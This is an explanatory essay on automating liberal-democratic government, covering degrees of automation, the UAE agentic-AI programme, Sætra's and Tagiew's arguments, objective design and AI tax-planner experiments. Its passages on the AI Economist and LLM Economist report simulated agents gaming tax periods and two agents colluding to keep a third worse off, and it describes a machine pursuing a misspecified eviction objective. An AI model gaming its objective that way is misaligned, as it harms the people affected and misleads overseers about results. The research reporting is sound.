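# Should a Liberal Democracy Let Machines Run Its Government? Automation, Autonomy and Responsibility

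## What a fully automated government would be

In a fully automated government, machines would make and carry out policy, apply the law and decide individual cases without a person approving each decision. No country has such a government. If intelligent systems could govern well and ethically, should a liberal democracy let them? This question in political ethics has become practical because governments already leave many small decisions to software, and because AI systems can now do much of the government's paperwork, such as reading files, applying rules and drafting documents.

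The definition concerns "each decision", so it leaves room for people in other roles. Somebody would have to build the machines and set their goals, and somebody might keep the power to switch them off. The operator is the person or public body that sets a system to work and is in a position to supervise, correct or stop it. In a welfare ministry, the operator might be a caseworker, the head of a department or the ministry as a whole, and these differ in what they know and in their power to step in. A fully automated government could therefore still have operators, and a large part of the dispute is about how much they could actually do.

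### The basic terms

A liberal democracy is a state in which citizens choose and can remove their rulers, and in which individual rights and law limit what those rulers may do. The research project Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), whose categories Our World in Data (2026) uses, counts a state with free and fair multi-party elections as an electoral democracy. To count as a liberal democracy, it must also protect individual and minority rights, treat citizens as equals before the law, and have a legislature and courts that constrain the executive. V-Dem found only 31 liberal democracies among 179 countries in its latest count, as Democracy Without Borders reported. In the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the United States dropped out of the group for the first time in over fifty years.

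Both parts of the definition are relevant to automation. A machine government might respect every right on the list but leave citizens with nobody to vote out, or it might keep elections but leave the courts with nothing they could usefully review.

An algorithm is a finite series of exact instructions that turns an input into an output. A pension formula is an algorithm, even if a clerk works it out on paper. In much of what is now called AI, a computer derives the instructions from large numbers of examples instead of a programmer writing them, and even the system's developers may struggle to explain a particular output.

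An AI agent can take actions as well as produce answers. *Digital governments at a turning point* (2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy states, gives governments a working definition of agents as systems that "perceive and act upon their environment with a degree of autonomy", using tools to reach a goal. (The meaning of "autonomy" in such definitions is disputed.) "Agentic AI" usually refers to several agents that divide a larger task among themselves. An agent in a benefits office could look up a tenancy in one database and an income in another, open a case and start a payment. The OECD therefore advises governments to control the AI model and also to decide which actions the system may take, at which points a person must approve, and how someone harmed by the result can get it put right.

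Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among several lawful decisions. Suppose a tenant applies late for help with the rent after spending the month in hospital, and the rules allow the housing officer to accept late applications "for good reason". The officer may lawfully accept or refuse the application. Much of the argument about automated government is about whether that freedom protects the tenant or endangers them.

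### Four degrees of automation

People use "automation" to mean at least four things, which causes a lot of confusion. The tenant might encounter any of them.

Digital services change how the tenant reaches the state. The tenant fills in a form online, software checks that no field is empty and sends the form to the right office, and an official decides. Askur, a chatbot on the Icelandic government's central website, is also a digital service. It deals with 90 per cent of citizens' correspondence, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), but answering these messages involves little power over anyone.

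With algorithmic advice, software gives an official a score, a warning or a summary, and the official decides. Brazil's Alice system, for example, searches public purchasing records for signs of fraud, error and inefficiency. In 2023 it checked nearly 191,000 purchases and triggered 203 audits, covering contracts worth about €4.15 billion. Alice counts as advice because an audit is an inquiry, not a verdict. The distinction between advising and deciding is clear in principle, but less so when an official has a few minutes for each file and no strong reason to reject the software's output.

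When decisions in individual cases are automated, officials no longer handle routine cases. Software grants or refuses rent support, and nobody reviews the decision unless the tenant complains. In Canada, before a federal department deploys such a system, it must complete a risk assessment, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the result. People still write the rule that the software applies, so a court can compare a refusal with the rule and find that the refusal was wrong.

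Machines that form policy would set the rules. They would decide who qualifies for rent support, how much they receive, and whether the money would do more good in hospitals, and they would revise these decisions as results came in. Courts would lose most of their standard for judging decisions, because the machine would also have written the rule. Critics could judge the rule only against the constitution and the objective people had given the system, meaning a goal stated precisely enough to be calculated.

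The four degrees do not naturally lead from one to the next. A state could automate every welfare decision and leave all policy to parliament, or let a machine set the interest rate and employ people for everything else. A fully automated government would have to automate both administrative decisions and policy. Automating policy is much the larger change, because machines would take over work that voters elect people to do. The word "agent" describes how a system works, while the degrees describe how much authority it has, so the same agent could fill in the tenant's form, recommend a refusal or issue one.

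### An old idea with new machinery

The wish to take government out of ordinary people's hands is far older than computers. In the *Republic*, Plato argued that cities would have no rest from their troubles until philosophers ruled them. He thought ruling was a skill, like navigation, and that electing rulers made no more sense than having passengers elect a navigator. He also denied the rulers private property and families of their own, so that they would have no interests to serve except the city's. Advocates of machine government make a similar point when they observe that software has no relatives to favour. In a later dialogue, the *Statesman*, the chief speaker argues that people and situations differ too much for a general law to prescribe what is best for each person. He concludes that a ruler with real knowledge would do better than any written code, which is a case for discretion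 if the ruler is wise enough to be trusted with it.

Technocracy, or rule by technical experts, is the modern descendant. The Californian engineer William Henry Smyth brought the word into use in 1919, and in the early 1930s an American movement under that name wanted engineers to run the economy in place of politicians and businessmen. The movement faded, but milder forms of technocracy became normal. Independent central banks set interest rates, and parliaments occasionally install cabinets of professors and bankers during a crisis. In both cases elected politicians delegate power that they can take back, by changing the bank's statute or voting the cabinet down. It is harder to say whether a state could delegate power to machines on the same terms.

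Chile made the first serious attempt to put computers near the centre of economic government. In 1971 the socialist government of Salvador Allende asked the British management theorist Stafford Beer to design a system for running the industries it was nationalising. In Project Cybersyn, factories sent production figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, where software checked them for departures from the expected pattern. Warnings went to the factory first and reached higher managers only if the factory failed to solve the problem in time. At the top level, people were to discuss the figures and make decisions in an operations room with screens and seven chairs. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before it was complete. Of the four degrees of automation, Cybersyn was algorithmic advice, and Beer meant it to leave factories more freedom to manage themselves, so it is a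 little unfair that histories often present it as a forerunner of rule by machine.

The term "algocracy" comes from the sociologist A. Aneesh. In *Virtual Migration* (2006), a study of programmers in India who worked for American companies, Aneesh used it for a way of organising work in which the software itself determines what a worker can do. For example, a supervisor does not need to forbid an entry if the form will not accept it. Writers on politics have since widened the term. Here it means rule by algorithm and covers any system in which algorithms make or shape public decisions, so a country can have a good deal of algocracy without being close to a fully automated government.

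### Where governments stand in late 2026

By that broad measure, nearly every rich democracy is already partly an algocracy. The OECD surveyed 36 of its member countries and found that 35 used AI in at least one area of government. Thirty-one used it for internal processes and 27 in public services. Only 13 used it to support policymaking, slightly more than the 11 of 33 that had reported doing so two years earlier. In that role, it assists officials. Britain's Parlex, for example, finds what members of parliament have said on a subject so that officials can refine a policy before ministers introduce it. Thirteen countries also used generative AI to draft policy documents or help draft them.

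These figures cover 2023 and 2024, before agents were in wide use, and leave out Germany and the United States. They probably understate present use by some margin. The survey's finding on evaluation may stay current for longer. Only 10 of the 36 countries had done any study of what their AI systems achieved or cost, although half said that evidence of likely savings or efficiency guided their decisions to adopt them. Without such studies, a government is poorly placed to judge whether a machine could govern.

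With agents, the most advanced government AI has started to act as well as advise. Estonia's Bürokratt, still at an early stage, is a network of government AI systems that people use through a single channel. Its designers intend that a citizen will be able to ask for a new passport and an agent will arrange it with the relevant authority, with the citizen confirming the important steps. The World Economic Forum (2026) has sorted 70 government functions, including permits, fraud detection and eligibility decisions, by how much agents could add and how hard it would be to deploy them responsibly. *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), written by officials from several countries as the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, describes a change in which a person sets the goal and the boundaries but no longer directs each step. It also says that the technology is developing faster than the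 safeguards.

So far, organisations keep agents within fairly tight limits. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 companies and public bodies that build or use agents. None said it had deployed agents with unrestricted autonomy, according to a Korean summary of the study, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026). They usually fixed the range of tasks in advance and required a person's approval for irreversible steps, such as making a payment or deleting data. The sample is small and leans towards Japan. The researchers approached 74 organisations and interviewed 25, nine of them from Japan. The interviews are still some evidence that the organisations closest to these systems do not yet let them take irreversible steps unsupervised.

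### The Emirati programme

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and says the government will assess ministers and heads of agencies on how quickly they adopt the system. The office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* reports that in May the cabinet approved a first list of services for the public and businesses, along with training for 80,000 federal employees.

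The programme covers policy, at least in name. "AI now helps design programmes and policies," the prime minister said in the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. In August more than 100 federal officials attended the launch of a separate track for strategy, foresight and policy. Huda Al Hashimi summarised the approach as "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

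That slogan is hard to square with "autonomous decision-making", and later announcements have not fully resolved the tension. On 25 November the cabinet approved a full strategy, which now aims to move half of operations, services and procedures to models "supported by" agentic AI, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*. The strategy also aims to halve the time that operations take and to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's output by 90 per cent, a figure that means little without a baseline. The first product for the general public will be Mira, an agent that will let people ask for government services in their own words from March 2027, which sounds mostly like a digital service. In the spring announcements the government named no class of decision that a machine may take alone, and it left targets and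 indicators to teams inside each ministry. Since their ministers will be judged on speed, those teams have some reason to be generous about what they count towards the target. The programme could end as a very large set of digital services or as something much closer to automated administration, and either result would be compatible with the 50 per cent target.

However the Emirati programme turns out, it will not settle whether a liberal democracy should let machines run its government, because the Emirates is not one. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) explains that the state bans political parties and that seven hereditary rulers ultimately hold all executive, legislative and judicial authority. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, gives the country 5 points out of 40 for political rights and 13 out of 60 for civil liberties. The programme may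 show whether agents can do a ministry's work cheaply and accurately, which would be useful to know in any country. But voters in a democracy would lose control over a decision that a ministry handed to a machine, while Emirati voters had no control to lose. No state with competitive elections has tried anything on this scale, although Albania has appointed a virtual minister.

### Two questions

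The first question is whether full automation would be desirable if it worked. The mistakes today's systems make show only that it is too early to automate government fully. It is more interesting to suppose that the machines are competent, and perhaps fairer than the officials they replace, and to ask whether citizens would still lose something they have good reason to keep.

The second question is who would be responsible. If the machine wrongly refuses a tenant, the tenant could blame the minister who approved the system, the company that built it or the official who was supposed to watch it, and each of them could, with some justification, blame the others. Even an excellent government would face this problem, because it would still make errors about particular people. The answer also bears on the first question, because if nobody could fairly be held responsible for the refusal, that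 would be a reason not to let the machine decide, however rarely it made mistakes.

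## How it would work, from choosing goals to deciding cases

Before a machine could pay or refuse a tenant's rent support, somebody would have to decide what the support is for, state that purpose as an objective, find the policy that best serves it and write the policy as rules a computer can execute. Software would then apply the rules to the tenant's file, and somebody would have to notice and correct any wrong result. Machines could do most of this work, but each step still leaves people with choices, some of which are easy to miss.

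### Choosing the values

Rent support might exist to prevent homelessness, to reduce inequality or to help people move to where the jobs are. These aims conflict. A grant that goes only to the poorest tenants may prevent the most homelessness but discourage some of them from earning more. Citizens disagree about which aims matter most, and at this step they settle on a ranking through politics, stated in ordinary words that are usually vague enough for a majority to accept.

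People still choose the goals in Sætra's (2020) defence of machine policymaking, *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*. He imagines a society that finds a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give it information, constraints and goals, and it returns decisions. Rigorous tests show that the box is significantly better than human experts at making policies that reach the goals, and nobody has found a major error. But nobody can work out how it reasons, even afterwards. Sætra asks whether the society should use it. The thought experiment lets him set aside whether AI will ever be good enough, and he wrote that readers can treat the paper as null and void if it never is.

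The case for using the box rests on three premises:

1. A society should judge policies by its own fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are.
2. It should implement the policies that come out best on that test.
3. In certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic policy, AI is better than people at finding and enacting the best policies.

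Sætra's preliminary conclusion is that AI should have the power to discover and enact policies. Strictly, this can apply only to the "certain areas" in the third premise. A parliament could also ask the AI for proposals and vote on them, so the case for letting AI enact policies needs a further premise that the vote would make policy worse or slower and has no value of its own that would make up for this.

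Sætra then tested the argument against five objections:

- Political nature: people need to take a full part in politics if they are to be satisfied.
- Legitimacy: people will not regard a government as legitimate if they have no part in it.
- Morality: computers should not make decisions that affect people's lives and wellbeing.
- Transparency: people cannot fully control a system that they cannot see into.
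- Accountability: responsibility for political decisions must be clear, and AI makes it less clear.

He replies to the first two objections that citizens would still debate and choose the society's values, and might find this easier to join than an argument about technical policy. He argues that the moral objection, taken literally, would also rule out self-driving cars and even brake assistance. This works against the sweeping version of the objection, but a critic could still object more narrowly to machines that exercise public authority, for example by deciding who gets help with the rent. On transparency, he suggests judging the machine by its results, as politicians already judge their economists. On accountability, he proposes that either the system's producers or a human council should answer for it.

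His defence depends on citizens choosing the fundamental goals, a human council supervising the machines, and backups being available in case the systems fail or people want to reduce the machines' role. He is less clear about what the council does. In some passages it only checks that the machines do as people wish, while in another a council "small or large" gives the AI its direction and goal. If a small council set the goal, it would be making the choice he reserves for citizens.

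On either reading, the argument supports automating policymaking but not letting a machine choose values. Sætra's technocrats, human or artificial, "are not given the power to determine the goals of society". The first premise would make little sense otherwise, because under it, the machine's policies are tested against the society's values. Government could still be fully automated under this plan, as long as people set the machines' goals.

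### Turning values into an objective

It is hard to tell machines what goals to pursue. Suppose parliament agrees that rent support should strike a fair balance between equality and prosperity. A search program cannot use that phrase as its objective, because it needs a number to increase. A language model could work from the phrase, but it would have to choose how much weight to give each aim. Parliament's choice would then have passed to the model without anyone deciding that it should.

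In a simple example, a country has two households and two ways of funding rent support. Policy A combines low taxes with a small grant and leaves the households with incomes of 30 and 70. Policy B combines higher taxes with a larger grant and leaves them with 31.5 and 58.5. Productivity, measured here as total income, is 100 under A and 90 under B. With two households, equality can be measured as 1 minus the income gap divided by total income, so 1 means equal incomes and 0 means one household has everything. Equality is 1 − 40/100 = 0.60 under A and 1 − 27/90 = 0.70 under B.

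| Objective | Policy A | Policy B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity × equality | 60 | 63 | B |
| Productivity × square root of equality | 77.5 | 75.3 | A |

Both formulas reward equality and productivity, and either would fit the sentence that parliament agreed on. Taking the square root makes differences in equality count for less, which is enough to reverse the result. (The two policies tie if equality is raised to a power of about 0.68.) The machine can calculate both columns perfectly but cannot determine which formula is right, because that depends on how much income the country should give up for a more equal distribution. Better data might correct the 0.60 or the 100, but no measurement of households can answer that question.

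A formula can also contain a value judgement that nobody noticed. With two households, productivity multiplied by equality always equals twice the income of the poorer one, which is 2 × 30 under A and 2 × 31.5 under B. The richer household's income doesn't affect the result. The same is true of the richest person's income in a larger population if equality is measured in the standard way, with the Gini index, which is based on the income gaps between all pairs of people. An extra euro for the richest person raises productivity and lowers equality, but their product stays exactly the same. Some voters would be happy to ignore the richest person's income and others would be appalled, but few would guess from the word "balance" that the formula does this.

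This step produces a formula whose value the machine tries to increase, along with any constraints on how it may do so. Constitutional rights would have to be among the constraints, because a formula that only adds up benefits would let a large gain for most people outweigh a serious wrong to a few. Choosing the formula and the constraints is political work, even when it looks like a technical task for the ministry's statisticians.

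### Searching for the best policy

The example supplied two policies, whereas a real government would have to find good ones among a vast number of candidates. *What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like* (Tagiew, 2020) treats this search as a problem of mechanism design, which starts with the behaviour one wants and looks for rules that would produce it. Game theory usually works in the other direction, from the rules of a game to how the players will behave. In Tagiew's design the rules are self-executing laws, programs that enforce their own terms, as a vending machine releases a drink once the coin has dropped. A search program produces candidate laws, for instance by genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and alters the better candidates and discards the worse.

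To score a candidate law, the program must predict how people would behave under it. It first looks for a reliable record of the law's past effects. Without one, it builds a theoretical model to guide its analysis of field data from the same or similar laws. If there are no field data, it uses existing economic experiments, and if those do not help, someone has to run a new one. When the data alone do not yield a prediction, the program simulates the law with artificial people whose behaviour it has modelled on the data.

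One of Tagiew's examples is close to the tenant's situation. In Germany a landlord can start legal action once a tenant owes two months' rent, but by Tagiew's account the eviction then takes more than a year. The delay helps the bankrupt tenant but makes small landlords wary of anyone with a poor credit score, so young workers get fewer offers, and large landlords, who can absorb the loss, can charge more. An algorithmic legislature could adjust the rule as the economy changed or introduce compulsory insurance against unpaid rent. Tagiew built none of this, and he calls the examples idealistic. The design also doesn't specify whose preferences the search serves. The program would run the same way whether they came from a dictator, an elite or the people, which is why Sætra's first condition matters so much.

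Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), a team at the software company Salesforce and at Harvard, had just tried this kind of search on taxes. In *The AI Economist*, four simulated workers on a small map gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses for coins. The most skilled earned about 22 coins for a house and the least skilled about 11. The workers learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Their reward was the benefit of their coins minus the effort of earning them. A second program, the planner, set the tax rates for seven income brackets ten times in each run, and the revenue was divided equally among the workers. The planner had data on incomes but not on skills. Its objective was productivity multiplied by equality, the formula under which policy B scores higher.

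What the workers and the planner learn keeps going out of date, because a new tax changes which work is worth doing and the workers' response changes which tax is best. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then gradually raised the highest permitted rate from 10 to 100 per cent. This second phase took 400 million samples of simulated play. No government could subject real people to that much trial and error, so the training has to happen in a simulation, and its results depend on how closely the simulated workers resemble real ones.

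The main rival was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the best tax rate at each level of income:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + α × e)

Here G is the weight society gives to people above that income, α describes how many people earn about that much compared with how many earn more, and e is elasticity, or how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. With G at 0.5, α at 2 and e at 0.25, the best rate is 50 per cent. If people respond much more strongly and e rises to 1, the best rate falls to 20 per cent. Elasticity is hard to estimate, and the derivation assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else's income.

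The planner's taxes scored 16 per cent higher than the Saez formula on productivity multiplied by equality. Compared with no tax, equality was 47 per cent higher and productivity 11 per cent lower. The planner did well even though the simulated workers learned to game the system by alternating between high and low incomes across tax periods. Zheng and colleagues also tested a tax schedule from the simulation on American online workers, who played for real money in groups of four. The schedule roughly matched the Saez formula on productivity multiplied by equality and beat it on a measure that gives more weight to people with less. These trials had no trading, because the researchers could not find an interface people could use, and the tax brackets had to be rescaled because people earned less than the simulated workers had.

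The journal version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) reports smaller gains over the Saez formula on the same objective, 12 per cent with four workers and 8.6 per cent with ten. In a simple economy where each worker makes a single decision, the planner set almost the same taxes as the formula, which is good evidence that the method works where theory already has an answer. In the larger simulation, the usual statistical estimate of elasticity was about 0.87, but the Saez formula did best with a value of about 3, partly because a tax on the most skilled worker also reduced what that worker bought from the others. This is a weakness in the older theory that simulation is well suited to finding.

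The journal version also contains a larger case of the two-household problem. When the researchers measured success by workers' wellbeing, with extra weight for those on low incomes, the Saez taxes always beat a version of the American federal schedule. When they measured it by productivity multiplied by equality, the federal schedule often did better. The types of tax were the same in both comparisons, so the result depended on the objective. Zheng and colleagues wrote that they did not endorse their schedule for the real economy and that more realistic simulations would be needed first.

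Later planners use language models. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated a hundred workers with ages, jobs and opinions drawn from American census data, and a small language model proposed new tax rates based on how the old ones had done. Its taxes came within 10 to 35 per cent of the best they could find with Saez's methods. In *TaxAgent* (2025), which used a different simulation, a language-model planner did better than the Saez formula. The results do not really conflict, because each describes an artificial economy with its own workers and measure of success. Neither shows what would happen to actual taxpayers.

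In one of the experiments by Karten and colleagues, the workers could vote for the planner. Two of the three workers kept electing each other and held the third's wellbeing about 25 per cent below their own, though nobody had programmed them to do so. Elections over machine planners could reproduce an old problem of majority rule, in which the majority keeps a minority worse off. Protecting the third worker would require a constraint that the majority could not remove.

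The search ends with a policy, such as a grant of a certain size that shrinks at a certain rate as income rises. By then, people have chosen which behaviour the simulation includes and which parts of the law the machine may change. The AI Economist, for example, could set tax rates but not move the brackets or tax wealth. Critics who follow the economist Friedrich Hayek would add that only the people a planner plans for have much of the information it needs.

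### Writing the policy as executable rules

A court can interpret "tenants on low incomes", but a program needs a rule that specifies which income, in which month, before or after tax. Programmers have been supplying such details for as long as welfare offices have had computers. *Rules, Computation and Politics* examines the program that calculates French housing benefit. Without access to its source code, the researchers replicated the calculation and interviewed the officials who wrote the law. They identified three types of small choice that had gone unnoticed when the law was translated into code. Such a choice could affect who gets support. If support stops at a monthly income of €1,500 and the tenant earns €1,499.60, a program that rounds to the nearest euro before comparing the figures will refuse support that the law would grant.

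One remedy is to keep the law and the code side by side. Catala is a programming language designed for legislation, and in *Catala* (2021) its developers used it for the whole calculation of French family benefits. The rules fill 27 articles of the social security code and various executive orders, and the program is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law. When the developers compared it with an existing program, the two differed on a rule that exempts one-child families in France's overseas territories from the income cap. Someone who tested the older program only on typical families in mainland France could have missed the discrepancy.

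The language that both people and machines could read is the part of Tagiew's design that has advanced most. He considered it the core of the system, since the search, the simulations and the courts would all depend on it. Programs can now check some legal code for mistakes that people overlook. *DueList* (2026), for example, presents a method for automated reasoning about lists, such as the children in a household, and its test cases include the income brackets for French housing benefit. The researchers still had to pick out and translate the relevant passages by hand. A checker of this kind could show that no income falls between two brackets, but not that parliament meant to put the brackets where they are.

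Language models may speed up the translation of law into code. Researchers at Georgetown University's Beeck Center tried this in four experiments for *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, using American rules for food assistance and for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. They concluded in 2025 that the field was still early in learning how to do it well. Models have improved since then, and a government might soon get a good first draft of its code in minutes. It would still have to decide what the code should do where the law is deliberately left open.

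A program could handle the rule that excuses late applications "for good reason" in at least four ways. It could refuse every late application, which is simple but would change the law. It could accept only the reasons on a fixed list, which is predictable but would turn away a tenant whose good reason wasn't listed. It could ask a language model to judge the tenant's explanation, or it could send the file to a person. All four are technically possible today, but they give the tenant quite different rights, so parliament has good reason to make the choice itself instead of finding out later what the programmers did.

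### Deciding the case

Once the rules exist, the software takes the tenant's income from the tax office, the rent from the lease and the application date from its own records, and returns a decision and perhaps a payment. This is routine for most tenants. The important human choices are which records count as true and who can overrule them. If the tax office still shows last year's salary for a tenant who lost their job in March, even a perfectly written program will calculate the wrong amount.

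Courts establish disputed facts and decide how the law applies to them, and self-executing laws would not remove that work. Tagiew underestimated it in expecting such laws to make much of the judiciary unnecessary because they need no judge to enforce them. If a tenant withholds rent because the roof leaks, and the landlord denies that it leaks, the code can stop or release a payment, but somebody must first establish the state of the roof and decide whether a leak of that size excuses the tenant. An AI system might weigh the photographs and the testimony, but it would then be acting as a judge, and the law would not be executing itself in any useful sense.

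Tagiew also expected narrow AI, meaning systems that handle a limited range of tasks, to fully automate the legislature and the judiciary in the near future. He thought automating the executive would require artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, because the executive must respond to unforeseen crises such as COVID-19. In the same year, Sætra listed pandemic response among the promising uses of AI but noted that the pandemic had disrupted many models trained on normal behaviour.

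Governments have since moved in almost the opposite order, using far more AI in administration and public services, which are executive work, than in policymaking. The reason is partly technical. Tagiew assumed that a system was either narrow or fully general, but current language models can read a statute, write code and use unfamiliar software without being built for each task. They can also draft a response to an emergency that no rulebook covers. Whether or not they count as general, they have weakened his technical reason for keeping AI out of the executive.

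His example still points to a difficulty. In the spring of 2020 governments had to decide how much schooling and income to give up to prevent deaths, and no parliament had supplied a formula for that. A machine in charge would have had to extend its old objective to a situation nobody had in mind when they wrote it, or stop and ask. If it extended the objective, it would be choosing values in the weeks when the choice mattered most. If it stopped to ask, it would need a council or parliament that could answer within days and still understood the system well enough to do so.

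Politics has also slowed automation of the legislature. A machine could already draft and compare far more versions of a housing law than any committee could. But before it can begin, people must settle their disagreements about the law, and parliaments exist largely to do that.

### Correcting errors

Citizens experience errors before the ministry learns of them. In *How French welfare services are creating ‘robo-debt’*, Inland describes how the French welfare office, which pays part of her rent, automatically put her in debt, and how she fought back. As a journalist, she could tell her story publicly. By her article's count, automated systems also put 400,000 people in debt in Australia, 40,000 in Michigan and 26,000 in the Netherlands, and most of them had no such platform.

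This step mainly handles complaints, and the right response depends on where the mistake lies. If the tax office had the wrong salary, an official or an agent can correct the record and pay the tenant what is due. If the program rounded the income too early, the ministry has to repair the code and find everyone else it refused, including those who never complained. An automated system could do this better than a traditional office, since it can rerun every past case in an afternoon. It could also repeat a new mistake just as quickly, so somebody has to test the repair before it goes live.

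A bad policy is harder to detect. The tenant's file may be accurate and the code may follow the law correctly, but the grant may still be too small to keep people in their homes. The results can show the planner this, and it can then search for a better policy. Sætra saw such continuous revision as one advantage of machine policymaking. But tenants sign leases for a year or more, so they might find it impossible to plan around a grant that changed every month, even if it suited the economy well. Each revision would also, in effect, be an experiment on people who had not volunteered. Parliament would have to decide how often the machine may change the rules and whether it may try different rules on different tenants.

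Mistakes in the objective are the hardest to detect, because the system's own figures will show success. Suppose the objective counts evictions, and the machine finds a policy that leads tenants in arrears to leave before the landlord goes to court. Evictions fall, but as many people lose their homes as before. More computing power would help the machine find such policies sooner. Somebody has to compare what happened to the tenants with what parliament intended, and have the authority to change the formula.

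## The economic case: cost, incentives and knowledge

The economic case for machine government is that it would be cheaper and faster, that machines have no private interests to put ahead of the public's, and that they can use more information than any official or committee. The disputes about interests and information are much older than AI. Governments have published plenty of figures on cost, but these measure quite different things, so the claim about cost is harder to check than it seems.

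### Time, money and results

In January 2025 the UK government announced that public services were missing out on £45 billion in "productivity savings" because they relied on outdated technology. According to Civil Service World's *Automating ‘routine tasks’ could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says*, a minister attributed £36 billion of this to automating routine tasks, £4 billion to moving services online and £10 billion to reducing fraud, which adds up to £50 billion rather than £45 billion. The minister expected a "sizable proportion" to be cashable, meaning that the government could take the money out of budgets, but only after substantial investment. Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) records that the Treasury left the figure out of its 2025 spending plans and described it as a long-term estimate of potential benefits. Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, called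 the method "perfectly good" but also "a guess", according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*. *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, lists the unsupported £45 billion under "hype", one of its four barriers to digital government.

A later estimate, the UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), puts the potential of AI in the civil service at £6.3 billion a year. Only £1.1 billion of this is lower costs, and the other £5.2 billion is the value of staff time. To produce these figures, analysts had a language model pick out over 1.5 million tasks from 200,000 job descriptions and score how far current AI tools could automate or assist with each one. The figures estimate what might be possible, and no service had become cheaper when the government published them.

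Saving time does not automatically save money. In one study that the framework cites, ChatGPT cut the time to write a business document from 27 minutes to 17, but a ministry pays the writer the same salary either way. It gains only if it then employs fewer people or gets more useful work done. In the government's trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, 20,000 civil servants saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026) reports a saving of 19 minutes in a trial at the Department for Work and Pensions, which left out frontline staff such as those in Jobcentres. The Department for Business and Trade's *Microsoft 365 Copilot evaluation* found small time savings on most tasks but no evidence that they had improved productivity, and colleagues without the tool had not noticed any improvement.

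Some published totals of time saved are based on very little evidence. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) says that software summarised 1.2 million probation meetings and saved about 200,000 hours. The ministry counted the meetings but assumed that the software saved ten minutes at each, and it calls the total an "illustrative estimate only". Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, points out in Global Government Forum's *Measuring up* that some studies ask people how much time AI saved them without letting them answer that a task took longer. Studies also rarely include the technology's lifetime cost.

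Some systems have had clearer success. An AI system at Citizens Advice Scotland, a charity network, cut annual costs from £500,000 to under £30,000 and waiting times from 24 hours to under a minute, according to the UK government's framework. The OECD found that Brazil's Alice system cut the time to process an audit from 400 days to 8, and that an AI assistant in Korea cut the time to prepare procurement documents by 70 per cent. Only the Scottish figures include costs, and none of the figures measure whether people got better advice or governments bought better goods. Similarly, a faster decision on rent support would not by itself show that the tenant received the right amount or kept their home.

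Promises that productivity gains would turn into substantial savings for whole organisations are "not yet borne out", according to the *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) from the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending. The office explains that a few minutes saved here and there rarely free a useful block of time, and that faster steps do not speed up the whole process if the work still has to wait for approval or human judgement. It had already found, in *Government urged to improve cost data to help boost public service productivity*, that some departments don't know what drives the cost of their services. Those departments would struggle to prove any savings they made.

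The explanation about waiting for approval can also support full automation. Nearly all these figures come from tools that help officials, who still approve the result. A fully automated government would remove that step. Suppose an official spends 20 minutes approving each of a million decisions a year. That takes about 333,000 hours, or some 208 full-time staff working 1,600 hours each. If each costs the ministry £50,000 a year, approval costs about £10 per decision. The ministry would save most of that, and the tenant might get an answer the same day, which matters a lot to someone behind with the rent. The case for full automation is therefore stronger than the disappointing office trials suggest. But the £10 also pays for someone who might notice that the tenant's salary record is a year out of date, and some of the delay gives people time to object.

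New spending on computing, licences, testing and appeals would offset part of the saving. The state might also face many more applications and appeals, because people can use AI to submit them. A tenant, for example, would have little reason not to appeal every refusal if an AI agent could do it in seconds. The National Audit Office warns that automated tools can flood public bodies with submissions, some legitimate and others repetitive or fraudulent.

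### Private interests

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different interests and whose work the principal cannot fully observe. Democracies contain long chains of these relationships. Voters rely on parliament, parliament on ministers, ministers on civil servants, and the ministry on the housing officer who opens the tenant's file. If the ministry judges officers by the number of files they close, an officer has good reason to take the easy files first and put off the file of the tenant who was in hospital.

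Public choice theory, which the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock did much to develop in the 1960s, assumes that politicians, officials and voters pursue their own interests, much as buyers and sellers do. Suppose a change to rent support would give 1,000 landlords £10,000 each and cost ten million taxpayers £1 each. The landlords will hire a lobbyist, but hardly any taxpayer will write a letter to save £1. The change may pass even if it does nothing for tenants. This can happen without corruption, and replacing one set of politicians with another would not obviously help.

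Sætra lists officials' pursuit of private interests among the traditional arguments for technocracy, and notes that human experts are vulnerable to the same criticism. A program has no career to advance and no relatives who might benefit, so it seems to avoid this problem. In 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, added Diella, a virtual minister in charge of tackling corruption, to his cabinet. The Independent Media Institute's *Ready or Not, AI Government Is Already Here* (2026) quotes a sceptic who calls Diella "just a chatbot" and says that the real issue is transparency. Diella runs on OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud. Nobody can bribe it, but the people who chose its model and wrote its instructions can have private interests.

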